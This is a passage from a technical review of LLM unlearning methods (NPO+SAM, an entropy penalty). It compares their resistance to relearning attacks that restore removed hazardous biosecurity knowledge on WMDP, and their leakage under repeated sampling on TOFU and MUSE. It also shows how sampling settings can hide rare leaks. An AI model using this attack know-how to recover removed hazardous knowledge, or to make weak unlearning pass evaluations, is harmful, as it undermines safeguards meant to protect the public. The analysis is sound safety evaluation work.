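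They also tried four other ways to smooth the forget loss. Gradient penalty adds ρ‖∇ℓ‖ to the loss directly, and curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient between θ and a nearby point. Randomised smoothing replaces the worst shift with an average over random shifts. Weight averaging averages several sets of weights saved during training. SAM has since been used beyond text, with *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applying it to make hallucinations removed from multimodal models harder to relearn.

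### Why SAM stops resisting noise on the forget set

SAM was invented to improve generalisation, but Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, give a reason to doubt that it would also make forgetting generalise from the exact answers in the forget set to paraphrases of them.

Tang and Khanna's theory concerns a small two-layer network that sorts images into two classes. Its neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. Each image is made up of patches, one of which contains the signal, a pattern that identifies the class, while the others contain random noise specific to that image. Learning the signal lets the network classify new images, but memorising the noise does not. Tang and Khanna assume that all the labels are correct, that the forget set is less than half of the data, and that the images have far more dimensions than there are training examples.

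Unlearning in this model uses gradient ascent on the forget set, with the objective

α × (retain loss) − (1 − α) × (forget loss)

where both losses are ordinary training losses and α is a number between 0 and 1. SAM applies to the whole expression, unlike in Fan and colleagues' method, where it applies only to the forget loss.

The proof builds on an earlier result about ordinary training. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared SAM with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method. Suppose a neuron supports the correct class and responds to an image's noise with a value of 0.3. SAM's shift raises the loss, so it lowers this neuron's response, say by 0.4. The response becomes −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero and its gradient for that noise is also zero, which means the neuron doesn't learn the noise in that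 training step.

On the forget set the sign is reversed, so the objective gets worse when the model classifies an image correctly. SAM's shift therefore makes the neuron respond more strongly, perhaps raising its response from 0.3 to 0.35. The neuron stays active, and the training step fits the noise much as SGD would. Tang and Khanna prove that the noise SAM absorbs from retained images stays below a constant. Their bound for forgotten images grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, as it does for both sets under SGD.

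Tang and Khanna show that SAM learns the signal in the retained images faster, so the developer can give the retain loss a smaller weight α and push harder on forgetting. They put the difference between the α that SGD needs and the α that SAM needs at O(√(d/n)), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of training images. This is too loose to show how large the difference is, because their assumptions make d at least as large as n², so √(d/n) is greater than 1, while α itself can't exceed 1. The direction of the effect is more credible, because when they lowered α in tests on CIFAR-100, another image dataset, models trained and unlearned with SGD failed first.

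In one ImageNet comparison, where the forget set was the images that the model had memorised most strongly, SAM raised accuracy on the retained images from 88.8% to 91.0%. But it also raised accuracy on the forgotten images, where it should be low, from 25.1% to 29.9%.

Tang and Khanna therefore propose dividing the weights by how much they matter for the forget set. They use SAM on the less important weights and seek a sharp solution for the more important ones, so that the model overfits to the forgetting. This is nearly the opposite of Fan and colleagues' advice to flatten the forget loss, but the goals are different. Overfitting may be useful for removing particular images, whereas Fan and colleagues want the removal to survive further training.

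The benefit for retained data probably does not apply to NPO+SAM, because Fan and colleagues compute the retain gradient at the unshifted weights. The result about the forget set is more likely to apply, since the shift in NPO+SAM also raises the probability of the forgotten material. In text, the noise might correspond to the exact wording of an answer, in which case NPO+SAM would be no better than plain NPO at forgetting paraphrases. This prediction rests on an analogy with a two-layer image classifier trained with gradient ascent, so it is little more than a reason to test paraphrases.

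### What flatness implies for sampling

SAM's objective concerns what happens when the weights change, but sampling leaves them unchanged. Someone who asks an unlearned model the same question 128 times gets 128 draws from the distribution at θ, and the loss at θ + δ plays no part in the sampling. This argument follows from the definitions, and neither Fan and colleagues nor Tang and Khanna makes it.

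Flatness describes how much the forget loss rises at nearby weights, so a model can be flat while still giving the secret a fairly high probability. For example, we can compare two possible results of unlearning with β = 0.1 when the secret is a single token that had a probability of 90% beforehand.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Secret's probability at the trained weights | 5% | 0.1% |
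| Highest probability within distance ρ | 6% | 40% |
| NPO loss at the trained weights | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Worst NPO loss within distance ρ | 11.3 | 13.1 |
| Chance of at least one leak in 128 answers at T = 1, p = 1 | 99.9% | 12% |

Model B has the lower loss under plain NPO, and model A has the lower loss under SAM. Model A is safer against an adversary who can shift the weights by ρ, but it leaks 50 times as often per answer as model B when the adversary can only ask questions. Training with SAM may find a model that is good in both respects, but the objective doesn't rule out this trade-off.

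The worst-case loss places some limit on the secret's probability, since the loss at θ can't be higher than the worst loss nearby. The ordinary NPO loss gives a tighter limit because it is measured at θ itself, and flatness does not tighten that limit further.

Changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the model's weights, but the change can be far larger than those SAM allows for. The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector by a matrix W to produce the logits. Dividing the logits by the temperature T has the same effect as replacing W with W/T, which shifts the weights by (1/T − 1)W. At T = 0.8, the length of this shift is a quarter of the length of W. If W had a length of 200, the shift would have a length of 50, while SAM allows for 0.01. A radius of 0.01 would cover only temperatures between about 0.99995 and 1.00005.

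At T = 1 the shift is zero, so even this connection disappears. Top-p provides no connection either, because it acts on probabilities the model has already computed.

Sharpness-aware minimisation may still help indirectly against adversarial prompts. Changing a layer's weights alters its outputs, and so does changing the prompt, so a model that withstands changes to its weights may also withstand some changes to its prompt. Fan and colleagues report that NPO+SAM resists adversarial prompts as well as relearning, which fits this idea, although *SAUL* warns that robustness to weight changes does not by itself imply robustness to prompts.

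Once a model has sampled an unlikely token, such as the 4 in £45.50, it continues from a context that greedy decoding would never have reached. A smoother model might be less likely to complete the secret from there. But NPO trains on the whole true answer, so the forget set already contains that context. The extra protection from SAM would matter most for openings and paraphrases that the forget set lacks. When the question comes straight from the forget set and the secret is the first word of the answer, SAM has no new context to help with.

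## The first tests of the entropy penalty

Scholten and colleagues tested the entropy penalty in the paper that proposed it, and the results favoured it. When they added the penalty and adaptive temperature scaling to NPO, a model's sampled answers scored almost exactly the same as its greedy answer. But these experiments are weak evidence about rare leaks because of how the team sampled and scored answers.

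### The model and the sampling

The TOFU experiments used Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft. The 99/1, 95/5 and 90/10 splits are named after the percentages of authors to retain and to forget. In the 90/10 split, the forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. Training lasted 10 epochs (passes through the data) with each method.

NPO's β was 0.05, so NPO still pushed with about 89% of its original strength against an answer that had become a hundred times less likely. The entropy penalty was therefore less likely to outweigh NPO late in training than it would have been at β = 0.5.

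Scholten and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9 to generate 1,024 answers of 64 tokens each, and measured leakage with ROUGE-L. They compared their method with plain NPO, gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss) and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of forget-set text.

### Limits on the leak rate

A sample can contain fewer leaks than usual by chance, so Scholten and colleagues calculate upper limits on leakage that hold with 99% probability.

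When each answer either leaks or doesn't, they use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard limit for proportions. It is the highest leak rate at which there would still be a 1% chance of seeing so few leaks. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the limit q solves

(1 − q)^1024 = 0.01

which gives q ≈ 0.45%. With ten leaks the limit would be about 2%.

These limits are too loose to show that the model is safe against someone who asks the same question many times. A leak rate of 0.45% gives a 44% chance of at least one leak in 128 answers. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, a tester would need about 11,500 answers to the question without a leak.

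Scholten and colleagues applied the yes-or-no bound to a Llama 2 model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had already trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. A limit that high requires about 80 leaks in 1,024 answers, so the model leaked repeatedly on these questions. Scholten and colleagues did not report this test for a model trained with the entropy penalty.

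ROUGE-L gives graded scores, which need a different bound. For any score x, the chance that the next answer scores above x is at most the share of sampled answers above x plus a margin

ε = √(ln(1/α)/2n)

where n is the number of answers and α, here 0.01, is the accepted chance of error. At n = 1,024 the margin is 4.7 percentage points. So even if no sampled answer scores above 0.5, the bound still allows 4.7% of answers to do so, and at that rate 128 answers would almost certainly include one. The margin falls to 0.6 points at 65,536 answers, the most that Scholten and colleagues plotted. They derive similar limits for the average score and its standard deviation.

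Each of these limits applies to a single question and only to the sampling settings used in the test, so a limit measured at p = 0.9 does not cover leaks at p = 1.0.

For quick comparisons during development, they propose a simpler measure, the expectation-deviation (ED) score:

ED = mean leakage + 2 × standard deviation

If the scores followed a bell curve, about 98% of answers would fall below the ED score. But leakage can be far more lopsided. Suppose 999 answers in a thousand score 0.2, and the other reveals the full secret and scores 1. The standard deviation is then 0.025 and the ED score only 0.25, although a sample of 128 answers has a 12% chance of including the full secret.

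### Less spread around a low average

The main comparison uses the 90/10 split. The last column is the full method, which combines NPO, the entropy penalty and adaptive temperature scaling.

| | RMU | Gradient difference | Gradient ascent | NPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, greedy answer | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Mean ROUGE-L, sampled answers | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
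| Standard deviation, sampled answers | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ED score | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Sampling did not raise the average leakage of any method. The full method's average is only 0.01 below NPO's, so nearly all of its advantage in the ED score comes from the lower standard deviation. The standard deviation was presumably calculated within each question and then averaged, since a pooled standard deviation of zero would require every question to have the same score.

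Scholten and colleagues treat even gradient ascent's standard deviation of 0.05 as evidence of substantial leakage, but harmless rewording could produce most of NPO's 0.06. In a 20-word answer, one more or one fewer matching word changes ROUGE-L by about 0.05. The full method might therefore have removed the rewording without removing any secrets. Reisizadeh and colleagues similarly object that ROUGE-L on TOFU can't fully capture whether an answer gives away the information.

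The averages don't settle the matter either, because the comparison lacks a retrained model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment on TOFU, a model that had never seen the forget set had a ROUGE-L of 0.41, about twice the score of NPO or the full method here. This is only a rough guide, since the two experiments may differ in other ways, but it suggests that an average of about 0.2 isn't evidence of remaining knowledge. Any leaks that matter would have to be in a small share of answers or questions.

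An average standard deviation of 0.00 limits such leaks but doesn't rule them out. If 4 of the 400 questions had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.004, which rounds to 0.00. A question would have a standard deviation of 0.4 if half its answers scored 0.2 and the other half revealed everything.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also criticise the evaluation for averaging leakage over single answers instead of looking for the worst of many. This criticism is fair to the ED score but less fair to the yes-or-no bound, because a limit on one question's leak rate directly gives a limit on the chance of a leak in k answers.

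Several of the most striking plots show results for a single TOFU question. On that question, NPO and the full method had the same greedy score, but NPO's sampled scores were spread out while the full method's were concentrated. The plots of the graded bound and of the limits on the mean and standard deviation also use one question, as do the before-and-after plots in the 2025 conference talk where Scholten and colleagues concluded that their approach significantly reduces leakage under sampling. These plots illustrate the effect well, but the 90/10 comparison is much better evidence that the effect is general.

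### How much of the effect is the penalty's?

The main comparison doesn't include NPO with the entropy penalty alone, so it can't separate the penalty's effect from that of temperature scaling. Temperature scaling gives a standard deviation of zero on any question where it switches the model to greedy decoding.

In their talk, Scholten and colleagues said that the entropy penalty reduces the probability of leakage, while temperature scaling prevents "tail events", the rare answers that reveal much more than usual. Someone who samples 128 answers to a question is looking for these rare ones. If Scholten and colleagues are right, results for the full method are a poor guide to how well the penalty alone would prevent leakage when a question is asked repeatedly.

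It is also unclear how often temperature scaling took effect, since the models' average confidence stayed well below the threshold during training. According to a figure caption in the paper, confidence rose considerably on the forget set and stayed about the same on the retain set, but according to the main text, it generally rose on both. Temperature scaling can single out forget-set questions only if the caption is right.

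The tests of λ_f, the weight on the forget-set entropy penalty, come closer to isolating the penalty's effect. As Scholten and colleagues raised λ_f from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of ROUGE-L fell towards zero on both the 90/10 and 95/5 splits. Answers therefore varied less under a stronger penalty, as the theory predicts. However, temperature scaling may have contributed here too, because a stronger penalty makes the model more confident and so triggers greedy decoding more often.

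### Leaks that top-p can hide

Setting p = 0.9 also makes it easier for the spread to reach zero. The penalty only has to raise the most likely token's probability to 90% at every position. The cut-off then removes all other tokens, so the sampled answers are identical.

The table covers a question whose answer depends on one token. It shows how the chance of the secret appearing changes as the leading wrong answer becomes more probable, at a temperature of 1.

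| Wrong answer / secret / all others | Leak rate at p = 0.9 | Leak rate at p = 1.0 | At least one leak in 128 answers at p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 33% | 30% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 16% | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 | 0 | 7% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0 | 1% | 72% |

The last two models get a perfect result when tested at p = 0.9, but at p = 1.0 both would probably reveal the secret to someone who asked 128 times. These probabilities are invented, and the real models may have done better, but Scholten and colleagues' sampling couldn't have detected the difference. Their design can show that answers vary less around a low average score, but not how revealing the worst of many answers would be at p = 1.0.

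The cut-off also hides some of NPO's leaks, so it may not favour the full method in every comparison. But it makes the standard deviation a poor measure of how much probability the model still gives the secret. Reisizadeh and colleagues later found that top-p affected leakage on TOFU more than temperature did.

### The cost to utility

The entropy penalty could make a model worse at everything else. Scholten and colleagues checked this with TOFU's utility score, where higher is better. They varied λ_f and set λ_r, the weight of the entropy term for the retain set, to 0.

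| λ_f | 90/10 split | 95/5 split | 99/1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.499 |
| 0.125 | 0.488 | 0.491 | 0.503 |
| 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.487 | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.469 | 0.492 |

Going from no penalty to λ_f = 1 lowered utility from 0.503 to 0.492 on the 90/10 split and from 0.503 to 0.469 on the 95/5 split. The second fall, about 7%, is the largest in the table. Scholten and colleagues see no consistent harm, and the figures mostly support that view. Utility on the 95/5 split was still 0.500 at λ_f = 0.5, and several models with the penalty did better than the one without it on the 99/1 split.

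Some of this variation is probably noise. For λ_f = 1 and λ_r = 0 on the 99/1 split, the paper reports a utility of 0.492 in one set of results and 0.496 in another. This difference is too small to explain the fall on the 95/5 split, although one pair of figures is a weak basis for estimating noise. When Scholten and colleagues chose the penalty's weights at random and compared utility with the ED score, they again found no relation between the penalty's strength and utility.

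### The dispute over varied answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that good unlearning should keep answers varied. Utility scores don't resolve this objection, because they can stay high while a model becomes repetitive.

Scholten and colleagues had tested whether the retain-set entropy term prevents this. They used TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, which were not in the training data, and measured the variety of sampled answers as 1 minus self-BLEU. Self-BLEU is high when the answers share many short sequences of words, so the variety score is 0 for identical answers and 1 for answers with nothing in common.

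With λ_f at 1 and no retain-set term (λ_r = 0), the answers were less varied than plain NPO's. Lowering λ_r to −0.25 raised their variety above NPO's. Utility was 0.496 at λ_r = 0, 0.509 at −0.125 and 0.504 at −0.25, so the added variety did not make the answers less correct. Utility fell to 0.490 at −0.5.

The variety test answers the objection well for unrelated questions, because it measures the side effect that Reisizadeh and colleagues infer from the form of the loss. But it used only the 99/1 split, where the forget set has 40 questions about two authors. The main leakage results come from a forget set ten times as large, which could affect other answers more. The test also left out questions about the retained fictitious authors, where a loss of variety seems most likely because these questions closely resemble those in the forget set.

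The two groups want different behaviour on the forget set. Scholten and colleagues deliberately remove variety there, and an operator who only wants to keep a password from appearing may be happy with the same harmless answer every time. A model retrained without that data would probably vary its answers, for example by inventing a different birthplace each time. An unusually fixed answer could therefore show an outsider whose data the developer had removed, even if it revealed nothing else about them.

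## Tests of sharpness-aware unlearning under further training

Fan and colleagues tested NPO+SAM mainly by fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material and measuring how much came back. NPO+SAM resisted relearning better than plain NPO. Other teams have since found smaller gains, and almost none in one much longer relearning test.

### Relearning hazardous biology

The main test used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, and the biosecurity part of WMDP. The forget set was text about biosecurity, and the retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues scored forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.75. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set for one epoch, or on 20 examples for two or three epochs. Each score is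 an average over five random draws of examples.

| | NPO | NPO+SAM | Randomised smoothing | Curvature regularisation | Gradient penalty | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy (MMLU) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Forgetting before relearning | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| After 20 examples | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| After 40 examples | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
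| After 60 examples | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| After 20 examples, 3 epochs | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

NPO's score of 0.37 is close to the model's score before unlearning, so training on 60 examples reverses nearly all of the unlearning. Those examples are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the test questions, so the recovered accuracy must come largely from knowledge that the weights still held. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a separate series of attacks on WMDP models that also led to the view that current methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

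If 0.37 counts as no forgetting, NPO+SAM keeps about 89% of its forgetting after training on 20 examples, 35% after 40 and 22% after 60. This is much better than NPO alone, which keeps 54%, 5% and 0%. But SAM only delays relearning, since anyone who can find 20 examples can probably find 60. After 60 examples, accuracy on the hazardous questions is back up to 63% with NPO and 55% with NPO+SAM.

In the last two rows, the attacker trains on 60 examples, counting repeats, and NPO scores 0.37 in both. NPO+SAM does much better when the attacker repeats 20 examples three times (0.59) than when it uses 60 different ones (0.45). Perhaps new examples push the weights in more directions than SAM training protects against.

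NPO+SAM has the highest score in every relearning test, tied with randomised smoothing at 40 examples. Weight averaging is nearly as good after 20 examples and needs no extra gradients, but its advantage over NPO mostly disappears after three epochs.

The gradient penalty's weak result is more surprising, because the penalty is the first-order approximation to SAM's objective. After three epochs it scores 0.43, compared with SAM's 0.59. But Fan and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight between 1 and 10, while SAM's ρ, which plays the same role in the approximation, was 0.01. Because these strengths differ so much, the comparison doesn't show that SAM's benefit comes from something other than a smaller gradient.

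To check whether the methods flatten the loss, Fan and colleagues plotted it around each unlearned model along two random directions. All five smoothing methods gave visibly flatter surfaces than NPO. But in a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are a poor guide to the direction an attacker's training would take.

General accuracy was similar after NPO (0.44) and NPO+SAM (0.42). Both seem to have damaged the model considerably, since the same model scored 0.57 after RMU, which disrupts internal representations. RMU's forgetting score was lower to begin with, at 0.66, and fell to 0.39 after further training on 20 examples.

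SAM raised RMU's score after relearning on 20 examples only from 0.39 to 0.42, but raised gradient difference's score from 0.45 to 0.65. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to its changing only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them. Consistent with this, RMU resisted relearning better when SAM's shift covered layers 1 to 7 than when it covered only the three layers being unlearned.

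Relearning can also happen by accident, when a user fine-tunes an unlearned model for a harmless purpose. Fan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning unlearned models on 60 examples of news articles, school mathematics problems or film-review sentences. NPO+SAM kept a higher forgetting score than NPO in all three cases.

### Relearning news and novels

On MUSE, Fan and colleagues measured leakage in two ways, both using ROUGE. The verbatim score compares the model's continuation of a forget-set passage with the real one, and the knowledge score compares its answers to questions about the content with the true answers. Lower scores are better on the forget set.

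| | Original model | NPO | NPO+SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim, before relearning | 58.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News, verbatim, after relearning | – | 56.57 | 51.47 |
| News, knowledge, before relearning | 62.93 | 43.93 | 42.26 |
| News, knowledge, after relearning | – | 57.58 | 54.74 |
| Books, verbatim, before relearning | 99.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Books, verbatim, after relearning | – | 67.52 | 58.38 |
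| Books, knowledge, before relearning | 58.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Books, knowledge, after relearning | – | 45.33 | 38.33 |

On the news articles, NPO+SAM's knowledge score after relearning was 2.84 points below NPO's, but it was already 1.67 points lower before relearning. Relearning raised the score by 13.65 points for NPO and 12.48 for NPO+SAM, so SAM reduced the recovery by only 1.17 points. In the other three comparisons, both methods started at zero, so their final scores can be compared directly. On the books, SAM's advantage was 9 points for verbatim text and 7 for knowledge.

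The two methods scored nearly the same on the retain set, with 41.58 and 42.58 for news and 34.71 and 35.48 for books. The original model had scored 67.01 on the retain set for books, so both methods removed much of its knowledge of the material it was supposed to keep.

Fan and colleagues also varied ρ, the length of SAM's shift, on the books. All the models in this test scored zero on both forget-set measures before relearning.

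| | Retain-set knowledge | Verbatim after relearning | Forget-set knowledge after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 34.71 | 67.52 | 45.33 |
| ρ = 0.001 | 37.41 | 70.90 | 42.50 |
| ρ = 0.01 | 35.48 | 58.38 | 38.33 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 23.91 | 52.96 | 40.52 |

They conclude that ρ = 0.1 stops the model from forgetting effectively. Their figures don't support this, because that model scores zero before relearning and has the lowest verbatim score afterwards. Its retained knowledge is what suffers, falling by about a third compared with ρ = 0.01. A developer who cared much more about preventing recitation than about utility might prefer ρ = 0.1.

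The row for ρ = 0.001 also gives a rough estimate of the noise. If a shift that small has little effect, as Fan and colleagues believe, the differences of about 3 points between that model and plain NPO are mostly chance. SAM's advantage in news knowledge is no larger than this, but its advantages on the books are two to three times as large.

### Results from other teams

In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) compared their method, PRISM, with NPO+SAM on MUSE. They used the same ρ of 0.01. The closest comparison for NPO+SAM is NPO plus a retain loss, although the two methods weight their loss terms differently. The table shows forget-set scores after 100 steps of relearning.

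| | Verbatim, NPO | Verbatim, NPO+SAM | Knowledge, NPO | Knowledge, NPO+SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 100 examples | 17.5 | 17.4 | 32.3 | 33.6 |
| Books, 200 examples | 18.5 | 16.6 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Books, 400 examples | 17.6 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| News | 57.8 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SAM's 4.5-point advantage in the verbatim result on news nearly replicates the 5.1-point advantage in the original experiment. The 7-point advantage in knowledge of the books did not reappear. The two methods' knowledge scores average 34.2 and 34.0 over the three sizes of relearning set.

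SAM seems to protect better against recitation than against the recovery of facts. PRISM contains a similar sharpness-aware step, and when Yan and colleagues removed it, the verbatim score on the books after relearning rose from 6.8 to 16.7. The knowledge score barely changed, from 33.0 to 32.3. For a secret such as a birthplace or a price, the knowledge score is more relevant, since a questioner wants the fact rather than the passage.

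Yan and colleagues also found NPO+SAM unstable. Its score on the retained material about the books could fall to almost zero if unlearning went on too long. Stopping earlier avoided this, but 50 steps of relearning on 400 examples then cut the score from 32.8 to 8.7, while the score for NPO with a retain loss fell only from 30.3 to 25.0. The NPO+SAM model's forget-set knowledge score was zero after those 50 steps, but this is weak evidence of robust forgetting because the model could barely answer questions about related material either. After 100 steps, it had regained both the forgotten and the retained knowledge. Each training step took 11.1 seconds with SAM and 7.7 without it.

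*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* used a harder test and a larger, newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The forget set was split into two parts, chosen so that the facts in one reveal as little as possible about those in the other. After the model had unlearned both parts, the attacker trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the remaining 20%. Success therefore meant recovering facts that the attacker did not supply. Relearning lasted 100 epochs on WMDP and 30 on a set of dated twentieth-century events, and the reported score is the highest smoothed accuracy reached during relearning.

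| | Before unlearning | NPO after relearning | NPO+SAM after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| WMDP biosecurity | 64.0% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 63.4% | 62.9% |

Unlearning had reduced accuracy to between 24% and 29% in all these cases. On cybersecurity and dates, SAM made practically no difference to how much accuracy the model regained with further training. On biosecurity, SAM kept accuracy nearly 5 points lower, but the model still regained most of what it had lost.

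These results are consistent with the first WMDP experiment, in which NPO+SAM lost more than three quarters of its forgetting after one pass through 60 examples. Little should therefore survive 100 epochs on most of the forget set. SAM increases the amount of training needed to reverse unlearning, but an attacker with plenty of examples and time can still do that training.

The comparison also wasn't perfectly matched, because the experimenters stopped unlearning at a different level of damage to ordinary text prediction for each method. On cybersecurity, the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 58% with NPO and by only 10% with NPO+SAM. SAM therefore reached a similar level of forgetting with much less damage on that measure, even if the forgetting didn't last.

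SAM helped more with other unlearning losses than with NPO. One of them, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of some of the model's internal layers away from their original directions. Adding SAM to it cut biosecurity accuracy after relearning from 58.8% to 48.5%. When the experimenters also filtered out the parts of each update that many examples share, SAM cut cybersecurity accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 28.5%, which is close to chance, but slightly raised biosecurity accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent. That seems fair overall, but the poor results with NPO may be partly due to NPO itself.

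More recent work also suggests that SAM is not the best way to shape the loss surface. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) uses the same Zephyr model and biosecurity questions, and NPO's score again falls to 0.37 after relearning on 60 examples. NPO with BECON, which combines terms that control the curvature of the loss with one that favours a plateau, still scores 0.64. NPO+SAM scored 0.45 in Fan and colleagues' version of this test. The two experiments may differ in their details, but the gap is large.

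### Hallucinated objects in image captions

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* tests a similar idea on models that describe images. These models often mention objects that aren't in the image, and an earlier method, EFUF, trains them against such phrases while rewarding accurate ones. The new method, SARE, selects training data as EFUF does and applies SAM to the part of the loss that suppresses the false phrases.

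The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights, here on about 10,000 examples from the original training data.

| | LLaVA, EFUF | LLaVA, SARE | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| After relearning on 60 examples | 45.8 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
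| After relearning on 140 examples | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
| After LoRA fine-tuning | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |

SARE starts from a lower rate than EFUF, and its rate also rises less after relearning on 140 examples. The increase is 0.2 points for SARE and 7.1 for EFUF on LLaVA, and 8.5 and 15.5 points on mPLUG-Owl. Unlike in the text experiments, SAM also improved the result before any relearning.

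These gains depend heavily on ρ. On LLaVA, the hallucination rate was 44.0% at ρ = 0.01, 29.1% at 0.05, 29.5% at 0.10 and 50.2% at 0.15, where the benefit had disappeared. The main results give 34.4% rather than 29.1% for what seem to be the same settings. This 5-point discrepancy makes the almost perfect stability on LLaVA look less certain, but it is too small to explain the difference between the methods after relearning.

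SARE took only 7% longer per step than EFUF because it stores the processed images and trains a small part of the model. The experimenters thought measuring sharpness directly would take too much computation, so they treated resistance to further training as a sign of flatness. Their results therefore support SAM as a defence but can't confirm that flatness is the reason it works. The experiments also didn't involve NPO or secret facts, so they are only indirect evidence about NPO+SAM.

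### The first tokens of an answer

The relearning results all measure how well unlearning survives changes to the weights, not how much a model leaks when its weights stay fixed. Someone who samples answers from an unlearned text model is using it before any relearning. At that stage, NPO and NPO+SAM had identical scores on WMDP and MUSE Books, and similar scores on MUSE News. These scores are too coarse to reveal rare leaks, because WMDP counts multiple-choice answers and the MUSE knowledge score uses only one answer per question.

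One of Fan and colleagues' measurements does concern fixed weights. At each position in an answer, they compared the unlearned model's next-token distribution with the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i)

p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the two models give to token i. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With plain NPO, the divergence was small for the first few tokens, so unlearning had hardly changed how answers begin. The smoothing methods changed these tokens more. Fan and colleagues use this difference to explain why NPO+SAM also resisted adversarial prompts better than NPO.

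The same change could reduce leaks in sampling, because the rest of a secret often follows once its first token appears. If smoothing cut the first token's probability from 20% to 5%, the leak rate would fall by three quarters, even if the later tokens stayed just as likely.

But divergence measures every change in the distribution, including changes among wrong answers, so it can be larger without the secret being less likely, as in this invented example.

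| | Secret | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unlearned model 1 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.23 |
| Unlearned model 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Model 2 has moved further from the original, yet it gives the secret four times as often as model 1. Fan and colleagues also measured under adversarial prompts, so the first tokens may behave differently in response to ordinary questions. The finding suggests that SAM might reduce leakage in sampling, but testing this requires repeatedly sampling answers from the unchanged model.

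## Repeated-sampling tests of both additions

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested both additions by sampling many answers to each question from the unlearned models, without changing the models' weights. On TOFU, NPO+ENT leaked no less than plain NPO, although the entropy penalty is meant to prevent leaks in sampling. On MUSE, the published figures show no benefit from NPO+SAM, but they are much more limited than those for TOFU.

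### Two hundred answers to every question

The study first appeared in November 2025, and Reisizadeh and colleagues presented a revised version at ICML 2026. They sampled 200 answers to each forget-set question and estimated leak@k for powers of two from k = 1 to 128. They repeated this at several combinations of temperature and top-p, from nearly greedy decoding to T = 1.0 and p = 1.0.

| Benchmark | Model | Addition tested | Main leakage score |
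|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Entropy penalty | Entailment |
| MUSE news | Llama-2-7B | SAM | ROUGE-L recall |
| MUSE books | ICLM-7B | SAM | ROUGE-L recall |
| WMDP biosecurity | Zephyr-7B-beta | Neither | Multiple-choice accuracy |

Neither the entropy penalty nor sharpness-aware minimisation was tested on the other's benchmark, and no model was trained with both. Their results can't be compared directly because the benchmarks use different models, types of secret and scores.

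Two of the six researchers, Mingyi Hong and Sijia Liu, had helped develop NPO+SAM, but none had worked on the entropy penalty. The TOFU results are therefore the first outside test of NPO+ENT under repeated sampling.

Such a test is quick to run. The TOFU task has 400 forget-set questions, so one run needs 80,000 answers at 200 per question. Generating them took about 10 minutes and scoring them about 30.

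### Estimating the most revealing of k answers

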